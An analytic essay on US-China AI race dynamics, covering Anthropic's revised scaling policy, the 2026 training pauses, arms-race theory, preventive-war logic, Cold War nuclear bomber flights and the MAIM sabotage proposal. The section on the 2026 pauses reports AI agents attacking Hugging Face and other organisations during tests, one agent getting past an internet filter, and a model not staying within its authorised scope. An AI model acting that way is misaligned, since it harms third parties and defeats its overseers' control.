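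Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped by itself, less careful ones would set the pace. The new policy also commits the company to publishing roadmaps and risk reports.

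The revised policy ties restraint to the size of the lead, as the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* does. The revision is the clearest case in the table of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of competition. But weakening a commitment doesn't necessarily mean cutting safety work, and six months later Anthropic suspended some of its riskier work anyway.

Neither company's rule depends on the rival's nationality, and their closest competitors have mostly been American. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Arbel and Tokson note that the laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees financial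 and physical limits as the only constraints on either.

The same companies talk much more about China when they address the government. According to Transformer, OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note, one of those proposals was about copyright, which has little to do with national security. Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

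The contrast suggests that companies worry about competing with one another but cite China when they talk to the government. This evidence is not conclusive, because a rule that covers every other developer includes Chinese developers without naming them. The two pressures can also reinforce each other, since a company rushing to beat its American competitors benefits if the government exempts all American developers from safety rules in order to beat China.

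### The pauses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, it said that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

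On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, in which its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

OpenAI announced another pause in September, this time covering nearly all training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to outside tools. The company said it did so because an agent had got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed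 within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Incidents explain these decisions best. Each decision followed a specific failure, usually within weeks, and the company cited that failure as its reason. Better relations between the United States and China cannot explain the August decisions, because both companies acted before the two governments announced an AI dialogue in late September.

If the laboratories' ranking was changing every month, a comfortable lead does not explain them either. Legal liability may have contributed, since a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. Arbel and Tokson expect that without the pressure of a race, developers would take time for testing and safeguards "if only to avoid liability". An incident would prompt both fear of liability and alarm at what happened, so the timing cannot distinguish the two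 motives.

The pauses count against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it makes developers less careful. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, and the company restarted its largest run soon afterwards. Without competitors it might have waited for months or done the same. The companies also stopped only after something had gone wrong outside their own systems, whereas the race models are about precautions before a disaster. And the laboratories were protecting themselves as well as everyone else, since customers and regulators notice an AI agent that attacks other companies. Competition might still leave less room for precautions against dangers that have not yet appeared.

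The United States has loosened its export controls and, for reasons other than safety, allowed sales of the H200 chip to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably not let its rival buy chips that would help it catch up.

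But the Trump administration defined winning differently. David Sacks described it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and he argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Several officials also doubted that AGI was near, which in their view weakened the case for denying China chips. Policy was also inconsistent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* records that in April 2025 the government had banned sales of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The H200 decision is evidence of confusion or disagreement about what the United States is competing for, but it doesn't show how much care American developers take.

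### Whether the two countries are racing

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for choices made under the pressure of a race between states, because no such race exists. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, made this argument about military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which is based on how fast military budgets grow. Defence spending normally rises by about 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it rises by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent. Modernising forces to compete with another state does not count as an arms race under this definition unless spending grows abnormally fast.

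Scharre also objects that AI is not a weapon. In the opening of the article, which his think tank CNAS published separately, he compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which countries adopted across their whole economies. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he estimated that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition" among military organisations to put the technology to use.

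He is right about the label, but a test based on total military spending could easily miss an AI race. If AI is 1 percent of a defence budget, doubling it in a year adds only one percentage point to the budget's growth. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. Counting AI alone, that is well above Wallace's threshold, though fast growth from a small base is normal for a new technology. Defence budgets also exclude the private money that pays for most frontier AI.

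Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, objects instead that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This is the conclusion of his 2026 chapter "The most dangerous fiction", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He developed the argument with three co-authors in "When the chips are down" (2026), and one of them based the Transformer article on it.

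The article describes a decade of lobbying in which the technology industry cited competition with China. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. Military contractors, including Palantir and Scale AI, cited the Chinese threat to argue for larger Pentagon AI budgets and won government contracts in the same period. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposed policies that it said would help China gain superiority in AI.

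This record shows that many people who promote the race story stand to profit from it, but not that they disbelieve it or that it is false. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) reads the early writings of Altman and of Anthropic's Dario Amodei as showing a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* allows for both possibilities, comparing the technology industry to earlier interest groups that had privileged access to information and exaggerated foreign threats. Transformer acknowledges that American fears emerged after the Chinese government announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

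*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review by He and Heeks, assigns responsibility more widely. It attributes the narrative largely to securitisation, meaning that officials and policy commentators came to treat AI as a matter of national security and ideological competition, which on this account made them a receptive audience for companies.

The evidence about China is mixed, but most public evidence suggests that its government is not trying to reach superintelligence first. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. An article by the country's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The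 state has not pooled China's computing power in one programme, which a serious national effort to build AGI would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts long-term development in China with the pursuit of superintelligence in Silicon Valley.

Chinese companies are a partial exception. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI showed with o1 that the approach worked. But Chinese companies have much less money. When Transformer compared the two, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

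There are at least two problems with concluding from this that China is not racing. First, some of the same evidence would show that the United States is not racing either. The American government has not gathered the country's computing power into a single programme, although the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. Second, low spending on AGI may reflect what China can afford more than what it wants. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on scale. They might behave differently if the chip shortage eased.

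A country can also skimp on safety without aiming for superintelligence. The Cairo Review notes that American companies prioritize safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but that some of DeepSeek's models lacked them. It adds that Anthropic apparently tested DeepSeek's models and judged that they did not pose these risks. DeepSeek's reasons are unknown, but might include haste, limited resources or a different view of the danger.

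### How belief in a race can create one

Even if China is not racing now, it might start because Americans say it is. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Talk of a race sets off the security dilemma, and each round of investment then seems to confirm that the competition was real all along. Werner points out that Chinese leaders can hear what American companies tell Washington. If they believe falling behind in AI would mean permanent subjugation, their logical response is to catch up or stop the leader.

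The argument is older than the current generation of AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts it. An earlier paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assessed the risks of describing AI development as a race separately from the risks of an actual race, because talk of a race can itself encourage developers to cut corners. In a 2019 article summarised by CNAS (2019), Scharre wrote that falling behind was less of a danger to each country than the perception of a race, which would make everyone rush out unsafe systems. This is consistent with his view that AI competition is not an arms race, because it can have some of the effects of an arms race without meeting the definition of one.

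There is thin evidence of such an effect in China. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 said the American plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark describes the mechanism the argument requires, but it comes from only one person. Werner lists larger reactions, including export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and a $47.5 billion chip investment fund announced in May 2024.

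These reactions are a poor test of whether talk of a race matters. China was responding at least partly to American chip controls, which would have given it a reason to build its own chips even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, so the effort began before the controls of October 2022.

If the sceptics are right about the present, hostility between states explains little of the haste in AI development so far, and most of the benefit of better relations would come from preventing a race that has not fully begun. Prevention might be easier than ending a race already under way, but it would be harder to prove that it had worked.

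### Nuclear bombers in the air

The Cold War provides a better-documented case of a government accepting a known accident risk because of a foreign rival. From 1961 the US Strategic Air Command kept about a dozen B-52 bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times. American planners feared that Soviet missiles could destroy bombers on their runways with only minutes of warning. Bombers already in flight would survive, so the Soviet Union could not expect to escape retaliation by striking first.

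The danger of flying bombers armed with nuclear weapons was obvious early on, but the flights continued. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two bombs went through most of the steps towards detonation as it fell. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

On 17 January 1966, another B-52 collided with a tanker while refuelling over the coast of southern Spain, killing seven airmen. Three of the B-52's four hydrogen bombs fell on land near the village of Palomares, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over fields and houses. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took about 80 days to recover it. Spain stopped American aircraft from carrying nuclear weapons over its territory.

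The United States kept the programme going. In 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed cutting the flights. The country now had a working radar system to detect incoming missiles and a large missile force of its own, and he expected to save $123 million a year. The Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the two sides compromised on four flights a day.

One of those flights regularly circled Thule, an American base in Greenland with a radar station that watched for Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or its equipment had failed. On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of the B-52 on this duty. Six of the seven crew survived. The plane crashed on the sea ice about 12 kilometres from the base, where the conventional explosives in its nuclear bombs went off and spread plutonium across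 the ice. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, examined the accident in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and pointed out that a crash on the base could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, so the flight might have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

The Strategic Air Command stopped routine flights with nuclear weapons within days, even though relations with the communist powers had not improved. The Vietnam War was at its height, and North Korea seized an American spy ship, the USS Pueblo, two days after the crash. But by 1968 the United States had more than 1,000 land-based missiles and a fleet of missile submarines, so it could be sure of retaliating without the flights. In October 1969, President Nixon briefly sent armed bombers back into the air as part of a secret alert meant to pressure the Soviet Union over Vietnam.

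The case supports the claim that rivalry can lead a state to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Without the Soviet threat there would have been no reason to keep hydrogen bombs in the air, and no company was competing for customers. But rivalry was not the only cause. After 1966 the defence secretary and the air force disagreed about whether the flights were worth the risk and the money, although they faced the same enemy, and the organisation that ran the flights fought to keep them. The final change came when an accident coincided with the arrival of a safer way to achieve the same security. This suggests that giving a government another source of security may make it less willing to take risks with AI, even if relations with its rival stay poor.

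### What a sound test would need

The eight AI decisions are not enough to establish how much pressure comes from foreign rivals. They involve only three organisations, and the pauses all followed a single summer of similar accidents. Politicians and companies chose which reasons to publish. China is a popular reason for opposing regulation, and a company looks responsible when it says it delayed a product for safety. The cases are also limited to those that attracted attention, and a laboratory that shortened its tests to beat a competitor would probably not have announced it.

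A better test would measure, for example, how many days outside experts had to test each model before release, how many planned tests the developer skipped, or how much computing power it gave to safety research. It would then track how these measures changed after events outside the developer's control, such as DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. If foreign rivalry is the main pressure, American laboratories should have cut their testing more after R1 than after an equally impressive release by an American competitor. If they responded to both in the same way, the competitor's nationality would matter little. Changes to chip controls would allow a similar comparison, because they affect how close Chinese developers are to American ones without directly changing how American developers compete with each other.

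Studying government decisions would require a different design, since there are far fewer of them. Researchers could compare what officials said in private before a decision with how they defended it afterwards, as historians have done for the airborne alert. They could also compare governments that face the same rival but regulate differently, or the same government before and after a change in relations. The revocation of Biden's executive order shows why the timing of events matters, because someone who read only the later defence of the revocation would have thought that DeepSeek had influenced it.

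Much of the evidence on companies exists only in their own files. Outside evaluators with access to internal schedules and messages could establish when a laboratory shortened a test and which competitor its managers were discussing at the time.

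## How an AI race could lead to war

War is hard to explain as a rational choice, because it destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger state has a 70% chance of winning a war, and fighting would destroy 20% of its value. War is then worth 56 to the stronger state (70% of 80) and 24 to the weaker one (30% of 80), so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 56 and 76.

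Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fight even when both sides would prefer a peaceful deal. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that it has an incentive to hide or exaggerate, which makes it hard to agree on terms. Or the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, since no higher authority will enforce it. Political scientists call this second difficulty a commitment problem. AI could make both difficulties worse.

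### A promise that a rising state cannot keep

The commitment problem is most dangerous when a state expects a rival to overtake it. Both states would like a credible promise that the rising state will not exploit its future strength. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore launch a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

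Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced this kind of war to large, rapid shifts in power. The rising state can offer concessions to avoid war, but it can concede only so much before the shift, and afterwards it will not settle for less than it could take by force. Attacking is rational for the declining state if it is worth more than everything that state could get, now and later, without a war.

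The table applies a simplified version of this reasoning to the example above, in which the declining state has a 70% chance of winning today.

| Its chance of winning after the shift | Share of the prize available before the shift | Share that war destroys | Value of attacking now | Best peaceful outcome | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 20% | 56 | 44 | Attack |
| 50% | None | 20% | 56 | 60 | Peace |
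| 30% | 30% | 20% | 56 | 61 | Peace |
| 30% | None | 50% | 35 | 65 | Peace |

In the top row, the rising state could later take 56 by force, so it would leave its rival at most 44. Peace becomes possible if the shift in power is smaller or slower. A slower shift helps because the rising state can give its rival benefits that arrive before it becomes dominant.

How much war destroys matters just as much. If war destroys a share d of the prize and there is no time for compensation, it is rational for the declining state to attack only when its chance of winning will fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys 20% of the prize, the fall must exceed 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no fall is large enough to make attacking rational.

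A full-scale nuclear war would destroy far more than half of anything the United States and China could be fighting over, so the commitment problem does not imply that either will attack whenever it falls behind. It does make an attack a danger if leaders think attacking would do their own country little harm, or if they fear something worse than losing the dispute, such as the end of their state.

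### A rival close to superintelligence

Economic growth almost never shifts power fast enough to meet Powell's condition. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call such large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Superintelligence might be an exception if AI systems took over AI research, a process that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call an intelligence recursion in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year.

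A government that expected a rival's recursion to produce irresistible weapons would face the situation in the top row of the table, where a large shift in power is coming and there is little time to negotiate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to this situation and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of the commitment problem.

Fear that the rival will lose control of its AI adds to the incentive to attack. Suppose the declining state in the second row thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's system will cause a disaster that leaves nothing to divide. Its best peaceful outcome falls from 60 to 42, and attacking becomes the better choice. The rival could promise to stop before the dangerous point, but it might break that promise too.

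Either country could be the declining one. China has more reason to attack if the United States is pulling away, and the United States has more reason to attack if China is catching up. Mueller points out that even a state that already had AGI might attack to keep its advantage.

The shift may be smaller or slower. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, and that many of its benefits will take years to appear because people will still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. Brundage warns that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers from stealing their technology, so other countries would not be far behind an American breakthrough.

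*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

Nuclear history suggests that the strongest powers are restrained in dealing with each other. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack. States have attacked nuclear programmes, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

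### Crises and miscalculation

AI could also cause a war that neither side had planned, for example if they disagree about who is stronger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing measures are imprecise, so two governments could enter a war each expecting to win.

Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to show how private information about military strength can lead to war. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. A government that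 had used AI to break into its rival's military networks would have the same problem, because proving its advantage would help the rival remove it.

An AI race could also lead to war by making a government fear for its nuclear deterrent. Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, meaning that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop the surviving weapons. A government that thought its deterrent was about to become useless might fire first in a crisis. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other by surprise. Neither can safely trust the other without a sheriff.

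Writing thirty years later in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. This would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in the real world, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the attack even harder by using decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks.

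A near-perfect missile shield would not protect an attacker from retaliation either, because its rival could smuggle weapons in or launch them from underwater drones near ports. Fearon cites Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Moscow seems to have developed partly because of American missile defences. He also points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by much richer states despite its tiny economy. If AI leaves that protection intact, he sees little reason to race or attack out of fear that China will get AGI first.

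This is a strong argument against a planned first strike. It is less reassuring about a crisis, since leaders can panic over a capability that does not exist. Fearon thinks mutual fear in a crisis is more likely to cause nuclear war than a premeditated attack. Countermeasures also take time to build and can create new dangers. For example, Fearon mentions programming missiles to need no contact after launch, but admits this would be dangerous.

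Automation could leave leaders less time to correct mistakes. Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market flash crash. One side's automated systems react to a perceived threat, the other side's systems respond, and the fighting escalates before anyone understands what is happening. Existing hotlines might be too slow to stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that states might let AI make nuclear launch decisions, despite several governments' recent assurances that they won't, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

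Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But that evidence comes from wars in which people made the important decisions and usually had some time to reconsider, so it is weak evidence about fighting between automated systems.

### Taiwan

The United States and China could already go to war over Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The more both governments think AI will determine their future power, the more important those chips become. Washington would have an additional reason to defend the island, because the United States could lose its lead in AI if it lost access to the island's factories. Beijing might come to believe it could end that lead by cutting off the supply of chips.

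China's dependence on Taiwanese chips gives it a reason not to attack the island. Washington now allows China to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which are made in Taiwan, so China would also lose out if the factories there stopped working. Tighter export controls would weaken that reason for restraint. Moving chip production to the United States, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would protect the American supply but might make China doubt that Washington would still fight for Taiwan. The move could also take many years, and in the meantime Beijing might conclude that its leverage was disappearing.

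Better military AI could affect the fighting too. Fearon thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion, though the United States could make its missiles harder to find if it had time to adapt. Elsewhere he expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves when they advance. According to Mueller, either country might attack the other's AI industry during a war to gain leverage or weaken it, even if AI had not caused the war.

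### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for preventing such a war relies on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state would make an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, because it would know that its rivals would disable the project.

The rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit superintelligence. MAIM tries to get around this by relying on the project's vulnerability to sabotage instead of a promise. A rival might tolerate the rising state's lead if the rival could still wreck the project before it was finished.

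The threat of sabotage covers "destabilizing" AI projects, but *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define a precise threshold. Its clearest example is an attempt at an intelligence recursion, which could give one country overwhelming power or escape everyone's control. A state should expect sabotage if any rival thinks the state's project poses an unacceptable risk, so in practice each rival sets its own threshold.

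The possible methods form a ladder:

- **Espionage:** spies or hackers read a developer's internal messages and learn what it is building.
- **Covert sabotage:** hackers or insiders quietly damage training data, chips or the model itself, so that the finished system performs badly.
- **Open cyberattack:** hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
- **Physical attack:** missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or power plants.
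- **Wider hostilities:** a state threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they urge governments to develop more kinds of cyberattack so that they don't need missiles. They argue that a state could not escape the threat by putting its data centres underground. Construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

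*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, but that governments would have to maintain it. It recommends that they agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. It also recommends that they build data centres far from cities, make clear which actions would provoke which response, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. It suggests that AI systems might carry out some of these inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets.

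### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the threat is credible. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that a few well-chosen cyberattacks would be enough. But nobody knows whether they would be enough against a project with backups and several sites, and a developer that recovered in a month would have lost little. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a determined rival.

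It is also hard to know when to act. Progress towards superintelligence may have no obvious threshold, whereas an incoming missile is unmistakable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that AI may already be starting to speed up its own development, since AI agents now do much of the engineering. If people hand research over to AI gradually, a rival would have to decide how much automation is too much from incomplete and possibly misleading intelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal must change to meet the conditions for successful deterrence.

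The most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr points out that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first. He and his co-authors warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other's laboratories with near-paranoia. A state that thought it could build superintelligence before its rival attacked would also have a reason to hurry, since the superintelligence might let it block the attack.

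The table shows why this objection is hard to avoid. A threat of sabotage is credible only if the state making it would lose little by carrying it out, but the less it would lose, the smaller the shift in power that would justify sabotage. In discussing defence, Mueller similarly argues that a state with almost nothing to lose by attacking has little reason not to try, even when it will probably fail. Attacks that are hard to trace also weaken the threat of retaliation.

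Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), defending deterrence as better than the alternatives. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already rejected the main ones, arguing that unrestricted development would arm terrorists, a voluntary pause would collapse without verification, and an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would invite the attacks that MAIM describes.

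This reply has some force, because governments would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone endorsed the doctrine. But they can still choose whether to prepare and announce such attacks. Mazarr wants them to promise publicly not to attack each other's AI programmes, as part of a wider strategy built on resilience. That promise would also be hard to make credible, as he partly concedes when he says there is too little trust for promises to be enough. MAIM's case is strongest for the measures that make sabotage less likely, such as inspections and agreed limits, which would be useful even to governments that refused to threaten it.

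### Would a faster race be safer?

In a volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps bases her case for a faster race on the security dilemma. Governments that cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI begin to fear that waiting will mean facing a stronger enemy. She compares the period before AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty helped to produce crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that reaching AGI sooner would leave less time for such crises, and that governments could then use AGI to predict how a rival would react to sanctions, a blockade or a military move.

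Her argument depends on transparency as well as speed. She assumes governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. She admits that a state expecting a temporary advantage might prefer secrecy, and a race would strengthen that preference.

Brundage reaches the opposite conclusion in the same volume. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence, set up military contacts and agree on ways to avoid misunderstandings. With AI, the balance could change within weeks or months, leaving little time to build similar protections. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel that it had to strike first on incomplete information. He proposes common safety and security standards, with inspections to verify them and penalties for breaking them.

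Kreps is more persuasive if the main danger is misjudging the current balance of power. But better information does not solve the commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Greater transparency might confirm that one state is about to be overtaken. A faster shift in power makes this worse because the rising state has less time to offer compensation.

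The two also disagree about how long the ambiguous period will last. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, the period will be short anyway, and deliberately speeding up AI development would gain little.

### What would have to be true at once

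In a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash examined the conditions for a preventive attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites them, along with Wildeford and Delaney, in saying it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. China might not even want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to make better use of them.

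Taken together, these arguments suggest that a deliberate preventive attack is likely only if a government's leaders believe all of the following:

- A rival will soon gain a very large advantage.
- The rival will exploit it or lose control of its AI, whatever it promises now.
- Their intelligence is good enough to show what to attack and when.
- An attack would stop the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
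- The likely retaliation would be less bad than waiting.

If the five beliefs were independent and each had a 50% chance of being present, all five would occur together only about 3% of the time. But they are not independent, because clear signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratory would make the advantage look larger, the danger of losing control more immediate and the damage from retaliation easier to accept. The risk could therefore stay low for years and then rise very quickly.

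Better relations could weaken the belief that a rival will exploit its advantage, but they would do little about the fear that it will lose control of its AI. Because Taiwan is already in dispute, a war over it could start without all five beliefs, if either country misjudged who was stronger and had too little time to find out. For now, AI seems more likely to turn a crisis like that into a war than to make either country attack in peacetime.

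## The case for a national lead instead of stability

If good relations with China are hard to get and may not last, the United States could try to get so far ahead in AI that it does not need them. A country with a long lead could stop to fix a dangerous system without falling behind, which neither country could do in an even race. The leader could also offer its rival terms that the rival had little hope of improving by racing.

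Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, first made the argument in full in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, and Katzke and Futerman quote him as comparing it only with nuclear weapons. He thought a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let it use some of that time for extra work on alignment during the most dangerous period. Once China could see that it would lose, he argued, the United States should offer it non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation.

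Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He thought export controls on chips were the best way to create the lead, though he acknowledged that the effort might be futile.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) combines the same controls with a slower pace of AI development. Amodei wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposes outside evaluators in every frontier company, limits on speed that companies in democracies would agree among themselves, and whatever coordination with authoritarian governments proves possible.

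The essay also urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. It says they should refuse to sell China advanced chips, and should stop smuggling and unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again wants coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

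Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. Today's models are worth studying. By this reasoning, a country should wait to use its lead until its systems are nearly dangerous, which is also when its rival will fear them most.

### How much time a lead would buy

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to figures from the research group Epoch cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The article adds roughly two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. That puts the American lead at seven to nine months.

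Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but the present lead is too short to allow that long a slowdown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Amodei's view that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. In 2025 he suggested slowing by a quarter of the lead, which would now be about two months.

The pauses of summer 2026 fit within the current lead. OpenAI's lasted two weeks and Anthropic's lasted several, and each covered only part of the company's work. The lead is long enough for repairs after an accident, but not for a year of alignment research.

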